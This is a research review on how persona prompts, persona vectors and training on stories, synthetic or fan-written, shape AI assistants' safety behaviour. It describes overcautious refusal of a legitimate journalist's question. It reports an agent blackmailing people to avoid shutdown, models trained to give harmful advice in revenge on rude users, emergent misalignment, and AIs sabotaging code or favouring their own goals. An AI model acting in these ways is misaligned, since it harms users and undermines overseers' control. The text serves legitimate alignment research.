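Here v_r stands for the values the role suggests for this particular request, and c_r for the understanding of the situation that goes with them. Zhou and colleagues prove that the right role beats a fixed list, but the proof assumes that the role suggests exactly the right values and understanding. That assumption is in doubt for a character who exists in several versions.

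A label can also add something to a description. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) defines 25 personas by their levels of five standard personality traits. It notes that two of them, a Machiavellian and a narcissist, can behave differently when a model is prompted to play them, because the prompts name different concepts. The name "Atticus Finch" would probably add far more than "narcissist" does, including things the developer didn't want.

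### Telling a model to be a mother

Zhou and colleagues looked for good roles by having GPT propose candidates from areas of social life such as family, education and government. They tested each role on the safety benchmark SafeEdit, then tried 30 pairs. The best pair was "mother" and "principal" (the head of a school). The prompts named the roles without describing what a mother or a principal would do.

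The researchers used the roles in two ways. In the simpler one, the model answered as a mother and school principal. In the other, a critic playing each role also read the answer. If either critic rejected it, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to two rounds. For comparison, they gave the models a list of safety principles, again with and without critics.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

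| Model | No instructions | Principles | Roles | Principles with critics | Roles with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 53% | 59% | 32% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 50% | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 3% |

Combining roles and critics worked best by a wide margin. The paper's headline result, a drop in DeepSeek-V3's unsafe replies from 81.4% to 3.6%, required both. With the role prompt alone, 59% of replies were still unsafe, which was worse than with the list of principles. In a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the roles alone did better than the principles (20% unsafe against 27%), and adding the critics lowered the figure to just under 10%.

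Without critics, the role prompt beat the principles on SafeEdit in four of the five models, though only by half a point in Qwen3-8B. But the researchers had chosen "mother" and "principal" because those roles did well on SafeEdit, so the benchmark favours them.

A more serious limitation is that these benchmarks reward safe replies, so a model that refused every question would get full marks. In one of the paper's examples, the model refuses to explain how a person might try to discredit legitimate voices of dissent, citing the values it upholds "as a mother and a school principal". A journalist investigating a smear campaign might have a good reason to ask. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guardians do well because content that is safe for children is generally safe, but most people who use chatbots at work are adults who need answers written for adults.

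The blackmail test is less open to this objection, because the model had a task and could behave well without refusing anything. Anthropic designed the test to see whether an AI agent would threaten someone to protect itself. When GPT-4.1 could threaten to expose an affair, the role of principal cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. In a version about bribery, "principal" and "mother" together cut it from 36% to 8%. These results are for the best role in each scenario, but a developer would have to choose a role before knowing which scenario the model would face.

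### From a mother to a particular person

A name such as Draco Malfoy refers to one character, and a model can get him wrong. A model learns the word "mother" from text about a vast number of mothers, and probably learns something like a stereotype. Because the word has no canon, that stereotype can't conflict with what a single author meant.

In the SafeEdit tests, "mother" also did better than the vaguer "parent". Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that models understand concrete words better than abstract ones. They tested only social roles, not named characters. Their reasoning implies that a named mother, such as the patient Marmee in *Little Women*, should work better still, but this may not hold because a named person has faults and a history as well as values.

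There is better evidence that names change how models treat one another. In *Personality Anchoring for Social Simulation*, Javadi, Aksa and colleagues (2026) had language models play well-known film characters and public figures in 1,010 two-character conversations, varying how agreeable the characters were. Pairs achieved their shared goal 62% of the time when both characters were agreeable, compared with 6% when both were disagreeable. Part of the difference arose because agreeable characters chose more cooperative strategies, but agreeableness still predicted success among pairs that mainly used the same strategy.

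*CHARISMA* (Javadi, Róg and colleagues, 2026) had already found a similar pattern in how characters share information. Disagreeable characters competed for it, and agreeable ones exchanged it to help each other.

So a developer can make two models cooperate by choosing which characters they play. This doesn't show that naming a character works better than asking a model to be agreeable. The researchers also found very consistent results across repeated simulations, with a reliability score of 0.89 out of 1. Consistency is useful to a developer, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because a model that always played the fans' Draco would be just as consistent as one that always played Rowling's.

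The same name can also have different effects in different models. *Personascope*, a work in progress, measures how deeply models adopt personas. It found that Claude adopted a "Voldemort" persona shallowly when it was set up within the conversation, while GPT-4.1 adopted one deeply when it was set up in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Both the model and the position of the name changed, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. A harmless persona named Curie was also deep but didn't bring the drift that came with GPT-4.1's Voldemort, so a model can take on a role thoroughly without behaving badly.

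A role may also change a model less than it seems to. When Lu and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate one. If the Assistant persists behind a role, some of the good behaviour may come from it rather than from the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that models play named characters less strongly as a conversation goes on, so any good conduct that depended on the name could weaken too.

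### Adding a character directly to a model's activity

Besides prompting, activation steering can also give a model a character, by changing the model's internal activity. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering directions that each correspond to a trait, such as being evil or flattering people.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers write pairs of opposite instructions. For flattery, one instruction might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other to give an honest opinion even if it is unwelcome. The model answers the same questions under both instructions, and a judging model checks whether the answers show the trait. The researchers average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

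persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Anything the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, mostly cancels out. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method to base models, they used five pairs of descriptions and 20 questions for each trait. They kept 20 more questions for testing, so that the vector couldn't succeed just by fitting the ones used to build it.

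Researchers add the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, use this formula:

new activity = A + λ × ‖A‖ × u/‖u‖

A is the model's current activity, u is the vector, and the double bars mean length. λ sets the strength of the added push. At λ = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as A, and at λ = −0.2 it is the same length but points the other way.

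Zai and colleagues built their vectors from characters. They had Llama 3.1 70B speak as more than 2,100 fictional characters, using descriptions that people had rated as fitting each one. They then had smaller models play the characters and fill in a questionnaire about eight traits based on Carl Jung's psychology. For each trait, they asked the ten highest-scoring characters and the ten lowest five open questions each, then subtracted the model's average activity for the low group from its average for the high group.

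The vectors worked, though unevenly. Llama 3.1 8B normally scored 81.6 out of 100 for "extroverted feeling", and steering moved the score as low as 39.7 and as high as 92.4. Qwen3-8B's scores for "introverted feeling" varied by less than 10 points. These scores come from questionnaires, and a model whose answers describe it as considerate may not act considerately.

Zai and colleagues also found that a vector built for two traits together was only partly the sum of the vectors for each trait. This is a reason to build a vector from a whole character. If honesty and courage combine in Atticus Finch in a way that separate vectors would miss, a vector made from his name might capture that combination.

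### Would the vector carry the fan version?

It probably would, if the model plays the fan version when it produces the answers. A vector made from Draco's name is an average of the model's own performances as Draco, minus its activity as the Assistant. Suppose the model plays the fan version in a share w of its answers and the canon version in the rest. Then:

Draco vector = w × fan average + (1 − w) × canon average − Assistant average

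If w is 0.9, the result is nine-tenths of the way from a purely canon vector to a purely fan one. The calculation doesn't compare the performances with Rowling's novels.

The same problem could affect vectors for ordinary traits if researchers build them from characters. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derives vectors for five personality traits from 406 fictional characters, including Mr Darcy from *Pride and Prejudice*. The model answers a personality questionnaire as each character, so the scores reflect its own idea of that character. If its idea of Mr Darcy comes more from a romantic screen adaptation than from Jane Austen's novel, his scores will describe the adaptation's version more than hers.

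Averaging over many characters should dilute such errors, since one distorted character in a group of ten supplies only a tenth of the average. But the errors won't cancel if they are all in the same direction, for instance if the model makes every villain kinder.

No study covered here has compared a vector made from a character's name with both canon and fan writing. An experiment could apply the Draco vector to a schoolboy invented for the purpose. The invented boy has no fans, so if he began to wear leather trousers more often than a decoy garment, the trait must have come from the vector. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the vector might carry the fan version's manner but lose details such as clothes, especially if the questions used to build it were all about personality.

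If researchers already know how the two versions differ, they could make a more useful vector by having the model continue the same scenes once as the fans' Draco and once as Rowling's. Subtracting the average activations for Rowling's Draco from those for the fans' Draco would give a direction from canon to fan version. They could then measure how far the model's activations move in that direction when a user types only Draco's name.

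### Which Atticus Finch?

Atticus Finch seems a safer choice than Draco because he is famous for being good. But there are at least four versions of him, probably not mainly because of fan fiction.

In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, published in 1960 and set in Alabama in the 1930s, a judge appoints Atticus Finch to defend Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of raping a white woman. Atticus takes the case seriously, faces down a lynch mob outside the jail, and loses the trial. He is also gentle about his neighbours' racism and never campaigns against segregation. Readers see him mostly through the admiring eyes of his young daughter, who is at the centre of the story.

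The 1962 film, starring Gregory Peck, focuses more on Atticus and the trial. In 2003 the American Film Institute named Peck's Atticus the greatest hero in American film.

*Go Set a Watchman*, which Lee wrote before *Mockingbird* but did not publish until 2015, shows Atticus Finch in the 1950s attending a white citizens' council meeting and opposing school integration. He also agrees to defend a Black man, partly to keep the NAACP's civil rights lawyers out of the case. Some readers treat the book as a sequel, and others as an early draft that doesn't count.

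The fourth Atticus is the champion of racial equality whom people remember from school or know by reputation. A model may have learned this version best, because many essays, speeches and articles mention Atticus only as an example of moral courage.

Suppose a user asks the model whether a town should obey a court order to integrate its schools.

| Version | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| *To Kill a Mockingbird* | Probably yes, out of respect for the courts, though the novel doesn't settle it |
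| The film | Yes, with less hesitation |
| *Go Set a Watchman* | He would argue against the order |
| Popular memory | Yes, and he would help to win the case |

The question "What would Atticus Finch do?" has no single answer, and the possible answers differ on race, where a developer would least want a surprise.

Sticking to one book still leaves some difficulties. At the end of *Mockingbird*, Boo Radley kills a man who is attacking Atticus's children. The sheriff insists on recording that the man fell on his own knife, and Atticus eventually goes along with it. Many readers admire this decision, but an assistant that learned from it might help a sympathetic user hide how somebody died.

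A developer can make the instruction more precise by naming a trait, but this helps only if the trait means the same thing in each version of the character. "Be as thorough in defending people as Atticus Finch" avoids most of the disagreement, because he is a conscientious lawyer in both novels. "Be as fair as Atticus Finch" doesn't avoid it, because the Atticus of *Watchman* thinks his own position is fair.

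Quoting a passage gives the model more information. The scene outside the jail would point it to *Mockingbird* and show Atticus staying calm and polite under threat without giving way. That could help with an abusive user. But the scene doesn't mention schools, so the model's answer to that question would still have to come from something else, perhaps the popular memory of Atticus.

Written principles can settle the question directly. The developer could write:

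- Treat people equally, whatever their race.
- Obey the courts.
- Never help anyone hide how a person died.

The third rule contradicts what Atticus does in the novel, so the developer would also have to say that the rules take priority over the character. With these rules in place, the name contributes mostly a tone of voice and some guidance for cases the rules don't cover. That guidance may still be useful. When Zhou and colleagues combined their roles with a list of principles, Qwen3-8B did better on SafeEdit than with either alone. Having the model write a fuller description of the role for each question also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 74.5% to 80%. Both results concern roles like mother and principal rather than named characters, but they suggest that a name might also work better with principles or a fuller description.

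A model playing Atticus Finch doesn't have to be faithful to Harper Lee to behave well. A developer might well prefer the Atticus of popular memory to the one she wrote, and a fan version of a character could likewise be a better person than the original. The danger is that the developer won't know which version the model will play, or that the model will play one version in testing and another when a user mentions *Go Set a Watchman*.

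### Can human characters guide systems that surpass people?

Some critics of character-based methods accept that a good character might guide a chatbot of roughly human ability but doubt that it would guide a far more capable system. Their argument assumes the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character already learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many kind people and many clever ones, but nothing written by a kind mind vastly cleverer than any human, so the critics conclude that post-training has no such character to select.

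They also argue that training for greater ability would weaken the human characters a model has already learned. Suppose a model attempts the same hard problem many times, and its solutions range from the level of a good mathematician to beyond that of any living one. Training rewards the best solutions. The ordinary solutions draw most on what the model learned by imitating people, because its training text has plenty of examples at that level. The best ones depend more on methods the model developed during this training. As the process repeats, those methods gain influence at the expense of what the model learned from people. The final model might still talk like a kind person even though something other than that character decided what it did.

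One reply is that values and habits of reasoning can carry over as a model becomes more capable. Training on hard problems also rewards human traits such as patience and care, and discourages human failings such as distraction and wishful thinking. Developers can alternate this training with training on character, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. On this view, a model that cares about people has no obvious reason to stop caring at any particular level of ability.

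A little evidence suggests that a model can keep its character, or its ability to play one, as it gets better at reasoning. Claude has kept a recognisable character through training that greatly improved its reasoning. In the OLMo model that Jun and colleagues studied, training on tasks with checkable answers hardly changed how well it played either heroes or villains. But playing a hero is different from having good values, and neither example involves a model whose reasoning is too advanced for people to follow.

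The critics reply that a value can keep its name but change its meaning as its holder learns more. Suppose a kind man believes that goodness means obeying scripture, and later stops believing in God. He may decide that goodness was always about caring for others, and drop rules he once thought essential. Most people might approve of his new view. If a far more capable system revised its idea of kindness in the same way, people might not approve, and they would have had little chance of predicting the change.

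Another reply is that fiction does contain examples. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, immensely powerful AIs look after humans and are fond of them. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a superhuman mind called Old One helps to defeat a malevolent one. One suggestion for training data is the Harry of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, who in parts of the story reasons relentlessly to do good. He is human, and he is a fan-written version of a character, so fan writing would be the intended source of good behaviour.

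The critics object that humans wrote all these characters. Banks could describe a mind that had solved a problem no human could solve, but he couldn't write down the solution, so his novels can't teach a model how such a mind would think. The novels might still teach it what such a mind should care about, which is what the defenders need. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives the defenders some support, reporting that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble.

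Fiction can also weaken the defenders' case. Its best-known example of an AI that reasons relentlessly towards a goal is the one that turns everything into paperclips, so rewarding a model for reasoning this way might strengthen a villain's traits along with the useful ones. Characters from human writing would then have too much influence on a powerful model, whereas the critics mainly worry that they will have too little.

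Another reply is that people who raised their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superhuman person to follow. This is a fair point about how the critics compare the options, but it doesn't make the AI option any safer.

The critics have shown that imitation alone can't teach a model behavior it has no examples of, but not that a model loses its values when its abilities exceed those in its examples. The defenders can point to characters that have persisted through current training, and they have a plausible explanation for it. Whether these characters will also persist through much heavier post-training hasn't been shown.

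Researchers could learn more by saving copies of a model throughout its training on hard problems and testing whether each copy kept the same values in situations its character training hadn't covered. The critics' argument would look much stronger if the values weakened steadily as ability rose, but even if they held, the defenders would still have to extrapolate to models more capable than the last copy. Scoring would also get harder as the models improved, because people may not be able to tell whether a plan that no human could have devised is kind.

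## Do stories about characters change the assistant itself?

Training on stories can change how a chatbot treats its users, even when every character in the stories is human. The evidence comes from experiments that used stories written by language models. No study covered here has shown the same effect with fan fiction. An attempt to cause misbehaviour with human-written web pages, many of them about villains, mostly failed.

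This section is about how a chatbot behaves when a user hasn't asked for a character such as Draco Malfoy and wants, for instance, help with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping.

### Helpers who take revenge

*Story Imprinting* used a language model to write thousands of short stories in which one person asks another for advice about an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In most stories, the adviser helps throughout. In the "sabotage" stories, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

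The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 to write these stories when a user asked for one. They made three sets of 6,000 stories each, with 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories in the set. Another model then played users who wanted advice on 12 new problems, including insulin doses, mortgages and the circuit breaker. Some users stayed polite, and others insulted the chatbot partway through.

When the finetuning set included 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without any sabotage stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9%. In one conversation, a finetuned model gave careful advice about a breaker until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker. The effect grew with the number of stories. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, gave harmful advice in 18.6% of conversations with rude users when the set included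 100 sabotage stories, and in 59.9% when it included 2,000.

A chatbot can also give bad advice to placate an angry user. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second test with scripted messages in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. A user mentions having had hives and wheezing after taking naproxen, a painkiller. Later, the user insults the chatbot's writing style and asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is related to naproxen and could cause another reaction.

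In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the dangerous option after training on 100 sabotage stories. After training on 2,000, it did so in 8% to 64% of replies to rude users, depending on the question, so the larger set clearly taught it to take revenge. The 16% figure shows that even 100 stories changed its behaviour, but some of that change may have been that it gave in more readily.

### A preference shown only in body language

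In a second experiment, the advisers gave good advice in every story and never mentioned their own tastes. Only the narration suggested what they liked. For example, when someone asked for help with a spreadsheet, one adviser reached for the keyboard at once, while another's fingers stopped in mid-air. Two judging models read the stories, and the researchers threw out any in which the narrator openly named a preference.

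Researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind. They then asked it to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and giving emotional support. They also asked it to choose between working on logic puzzles and recommending comforting books or films, two kinds of task that were not in the stories.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
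| Adviser shows no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Adviser seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Adviser seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model can't have copied these choices from the dialogue, because no character in the stories makes such a choice. It seems to have inferred a taste from the characters' behaviour and applied it to the Assistant. Fan fiction has plenty of this kind of narration, since much of it describes what characters feel but don't say. But the experiment used thousands of stories that all implied the same taste, and fan stories about any one character would rarely be so consistent.

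### Characters who resemble the Assistant

The Assistant does not copy all characters equally. To compare their influence, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful advisers and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When someone told an adviser not to do something, the helpful ones began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

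After this training, when users told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect. The gap was smaller, at roughly 30% against 20%, when the rival character was polite but was asking for help rather than giving it.

The model had learned both habits. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive adviser's habit instead. This suggests that it had linked each habit to a type of character, and that the Assistant showed the habit of its own type.

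Some surprising similarities mattered. In another version, the advisers differed only in which university's name appeared on things such as their mugs and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 picked up the habit of advisers from prestigious universities such as Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, and the habit of those from less prestigious universities in 21.7%. But in preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people.

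If the affinity effect also applies to fan fiction, a Draco whom fans have made kind and helpful could influence the Assistant more than Rowling's bullying version does. This is an inference that nobody has tested. The Assistant could pick up the kind Draco's faults along with his virtues. If many stories showed him patiently helping classmates with Potions but poisoning anyone who insults his mother, he would be quite like the advisers in the sabotage stories. Rowling's Draco is openly hostile, so a model would have less reason to connect his behaviour with the Assistant's.

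The fan version may also have a weaker effect, because Draco is usually someone's rival or lover and spends little time answering questions. The Assistant learned less from characters who weren't advisers, even polite ones.

Researchers could test the idea by adding a harmless habit to existing fan stories. Whenever someone told him not to do something, the kind version of Draco could talk about owls, while Rowling's version could talk about toads in a matching set of stories. If the Assistant mentioned owls more often than toads after training on both sets, and the result held with the animals swapped, the kind Draco would have had more influence.

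### A problem for the persona selection model

*Story Imprinting* suggests its results may conflict with the persona selection model, which treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In most of these experiments, the Assistant wrote a story only because a user asked for one, and a novelist who writes about a vengeful adviser isn't necessarily vengeful. It's also hard to think of an existing character who is helpful and polite but talks about bees when forbidden to do something.

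The paper offers a different explanation, in which training attaches one reaction to a situation and need not change the Assistant's character as a whole. While the model writes a sabotage story, its internal activity reaches a state that represents something like "a helpful adviser has just been insulted", and training teaches the model to follow that state with bad advice. A rude user puts the model in a similar state, so it gives bad advice then too.

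The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Marks and colleagues already think that the Assistant's traits might affect text the model writes in other voices. If the model uses some of the same machinery for the Assistant and for helpful human characters, changing one could change the other. Most of the persona selection model would still hold, but it would be less useful for predicting the effect of a particular story.

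There is some evidence that ordinary human-written text can work in a similar way. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced particular answers. For an answer in which an assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. This was a statistical estimate for a single answer, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the training text.

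### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues, who also ran the *Terminator* experiment, found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad legal and financial advice, as well as the bad medical advice mentioned earlier.

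In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and included versions trained on secure code for comparison. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating better alignment with human values.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
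| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Under the persona selection model, emergent misalignment happens because a malicious or subversive character is more likely than a competent assistant to write insecure code without warning anyone, so training on such code moves the Assistant towards that sort of character. Miles Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o. They identified a pattern of internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and showed that strengthening the pattern increases emergent misalignment while weakening it reduces it.

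Costa and Vicente think that training on insecure code also changes how models play personas. They had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different personas. After training on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale or the other, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, but only to 48%. Answers from the same persona to the same question also became less consistent. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall measurably, so the models had not simply become less capable.

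Damage from the Assistant's training can therefore spread to the characters a model plays. A model trained this way might play a cruder, less consistent Draco, no matter what it had learned from fans, but the study didn't test any named characters.

### Villains among a million web pages

If a villainous persona causes emergent misalignment, the model presumably learned it from some of its pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text, using four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

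Vetter and colleagues first trained each model on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice about the same subjects. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. Most features respond to something fairly specific, such as sarcasm or requests to ignore safety rules. They looked for features that were more active after the harmful training.

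Next they used activation steering to test which of these features affected behaviour. About a fifth of the ones they selected could cause misalignment when strengthened in a well-behaved model, while features picked at random from the same pool almost never did. The most powerful, in Gemma 3 27B, activates in response to attempts to turn a chatbot into an "evil" version of itself. Strengthening it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice.

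Vetter and colleagues measured how strongly 23 of the harmful features responded to each of one million web documents. The documents that drew the strongest responses included stories and descriptions of dark, manipulative characters, accounts of abuse and domination, and sarcastic political writing. Many came from blogs and opinion posts, and others were descriptions of fictional characters from "fandom pages".

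Vetter and colleagues do not identify any of the documents as fan fiction. "Fandom pages" may mean fan-edited encyclopaedias. Some of the documents about villains could still be fan stories, but the paper gives no count of them.

### Why the villain pages are weak evidence about fan archives

A document can strongly activate a feature even if the model did not learn the feature from it, just as a photograph of a cat will activate a cat detector that was not trained on that photograph. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining text, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection as a stand-in and could not tell which of its documents the models had been trained on.

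Vetter and colleagues checked whether the documents could cause misalignment directly. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 of the most relevant documents, generated a question that each might answer, and removed website clutter such as menus. They then trained the models to answer each question with the cleaned document. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B. The first four rows use the highest learning rate they tried.

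| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents that activate the feature | 4.6% | 32% |
| Human-written documents chosen at random | 1.7% | 37% |
| Synthetic answers based on documents that activate the feature | 10.4% | 10% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 4.0% | 9% |
| Harmful medical, legal or security advice | 25–35% | 4–7% |

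The human-written documents mainly made the model incoherent. Gentler training kept it coherent but produced even less misalignment. The synthetic answers produced more, and those based on the villain documents produced more than those based on random ones, so the subject matter had some effect. But it had much more effect once a model had rewritten it as a chatbot's answer. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference.

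This makes it risky to blame fan archives for a chatbot's bad behaviour. A story full of cruelty might activate a harmful feature and still barely change the Assistant, because it looks nothing like a conversation with a user. But the experiment involved only a short burst of training on a finished chatbot, whereas in pretraining the model reads billions of words before it has an Assistant. The experiment therefore can't rule out that villain stories helped to form the harmful features during pretraining. To test that, researchers would have to add or remove such stories from the pretraining data, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

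*Story Imprinting* found that stories did change the Assistant, but this difference in results may come from the stories and tests used. Its stories were synthetic too, and they repeated one reaction in one kind of conversation, whereas the web documents varied in almost every respect. *Story Imprinting* also tested for the particular trait in the stories, while Vetter and colleagues tested for misbehaviour in general.

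### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Some researchers have tried to improve the Assistant by training models on examples of good behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the largest controlled test covered here. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a serious temptation and do the right thing. For another, they added the same amount about AIs that do the wrong thing. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

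They then gave the models thousands of two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The first column below covers questions with matching synthetic documents, and the second covers questions without them.

| Pretraining text | Chose the bad option, matching documents | Chose the bad option, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
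| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped far more than bad examples hurt, and adding good ones worked better than removing text about AI. The improvement also carried over to new questions. However, the models only had to choose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and they were too small for a harder test. The good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

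The researchers also tried fiction on its own. In one version, they added 5,219 rewritten public-domain works totalling 881 million tokens, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In another, they used 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character known only by a special symbol. Both worked much less well than the synthetic documents about AIs under temptation. The new stories did improve the model's choices when the prompt identified it as that character, so it may have learned good behaviour for the character without applying it to the Assistant.

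The rewritten novels are the closest to fan fiction in these experiments, since they put a new character into someone else's book. Their failure suggests that a kind character in a familiar story won't necessarily improve the Assistant. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers wrote the more successful documents around their own test questions, whereas the AI in the stories was often a minor character who never faced a similar choice.

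### Role-model fiction at Anthropic

Some organisations have produced fiction that gives AI systems a good example to follow. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for parts of the *Alignment Pretraining* work, and Anthropic has written its own.

Anthropic became interested in this question because some Claude 4 models failed the blackmail test described earlier. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures partly to the model treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from fiction in particular.

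Kutasov and colleagues therefore trained base models on stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. A first set of 14 million tokens clearly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The narration described their thoughts as well as their actions. Adding these stories to other training documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

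In the best-known result, stories combined with articles, blog posts and other documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories don't account for all of this reduction, since a large collection made up mostly of the other documents had already lowered the rate to 25%.

Training on conversations was more efficient than training on stories. In a different set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the Assistant gives thoughtful advice, and this reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% across three tests. The conversations may have worked so well because they showed the Assistant itself giving good reasons, so the model didn't have to transfer anything from a fictional character to the Assistant.

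Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features of the stories matter. They think psychological health is important, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. They did not test stories about kind humans, which would have been closer to fan fiction. Blackmail is also only one way for an AI to misbehave. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes others in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

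### Does post-training outweigh what a model has read?

One objection is that none of this matters much for a finished chatbot, because post-training directly targets the Assistant's behaviour and will overwhelm any small influence from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* partly supports this. Post-training removed most of the differences in dark personality traits between models. After it, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

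But the benefit of good examples survived post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effect of their constitution documents lasted through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Both research teams used less post-training than a leading chatbot gets, so the objection could still hold for commercial models.

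It is stronger when applied to fan fiction. The good examples made up 1% of the training text, and nearly all of them pushed the Assistant in the same direction. All 1.4 billion words of Harry Potter stories estimated earlier would make up about 0.3% of the same text. The stories would also portray Draco in conflicting ways, and almost none would be about an AI.

Timing matters too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the models chose the bad option 15% of the time with the late examples and 13% with the larger set. The 100 sabotage stories came even later, after GPT-4.1 had become a chatbot. Most fan fiction probably reaches a model during the long main stage of pretraining, mixed with everything else. *Story Imprinting* found that mixing its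 stories with other text substantially weakened the effect of similar characters in a base model, although a chatbot still picked up some simple habits despite the mixing.

### How synthetic stories differ from fan fiction

The stories in these experiments have little in common with what fans write.

| Text | Average length | Format in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Story Imprinting* | 500–1,000 words | Usually a chatbot's reply to a request for a story | To carry one trait that researchers can measure |
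| "Mental health" stories by Kutasov and colleagues | About 2,500 tokens | A plain document with narrated thoughts | To show how a good AI thinks and acts |
| Rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining* | About 170,000 tokens | A plain document | To put a kind AI into existing fiction |
| Fan fiction on Archive of Our Own | About 6,400 words | A web page, often with tags and chapters | To entertain readers and explore characters |

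The first kind of story has almost no plot. Two people talk, one of them helps, and the trait appears when expected, which makes it easy for a model to learn and easy to measure. But in a long fan novel, Draco might take revenge in the third chapter, regret it in the tenth and apologise in the last, and it isn't obvious which of these behaviours a model would apply to the Assistant.

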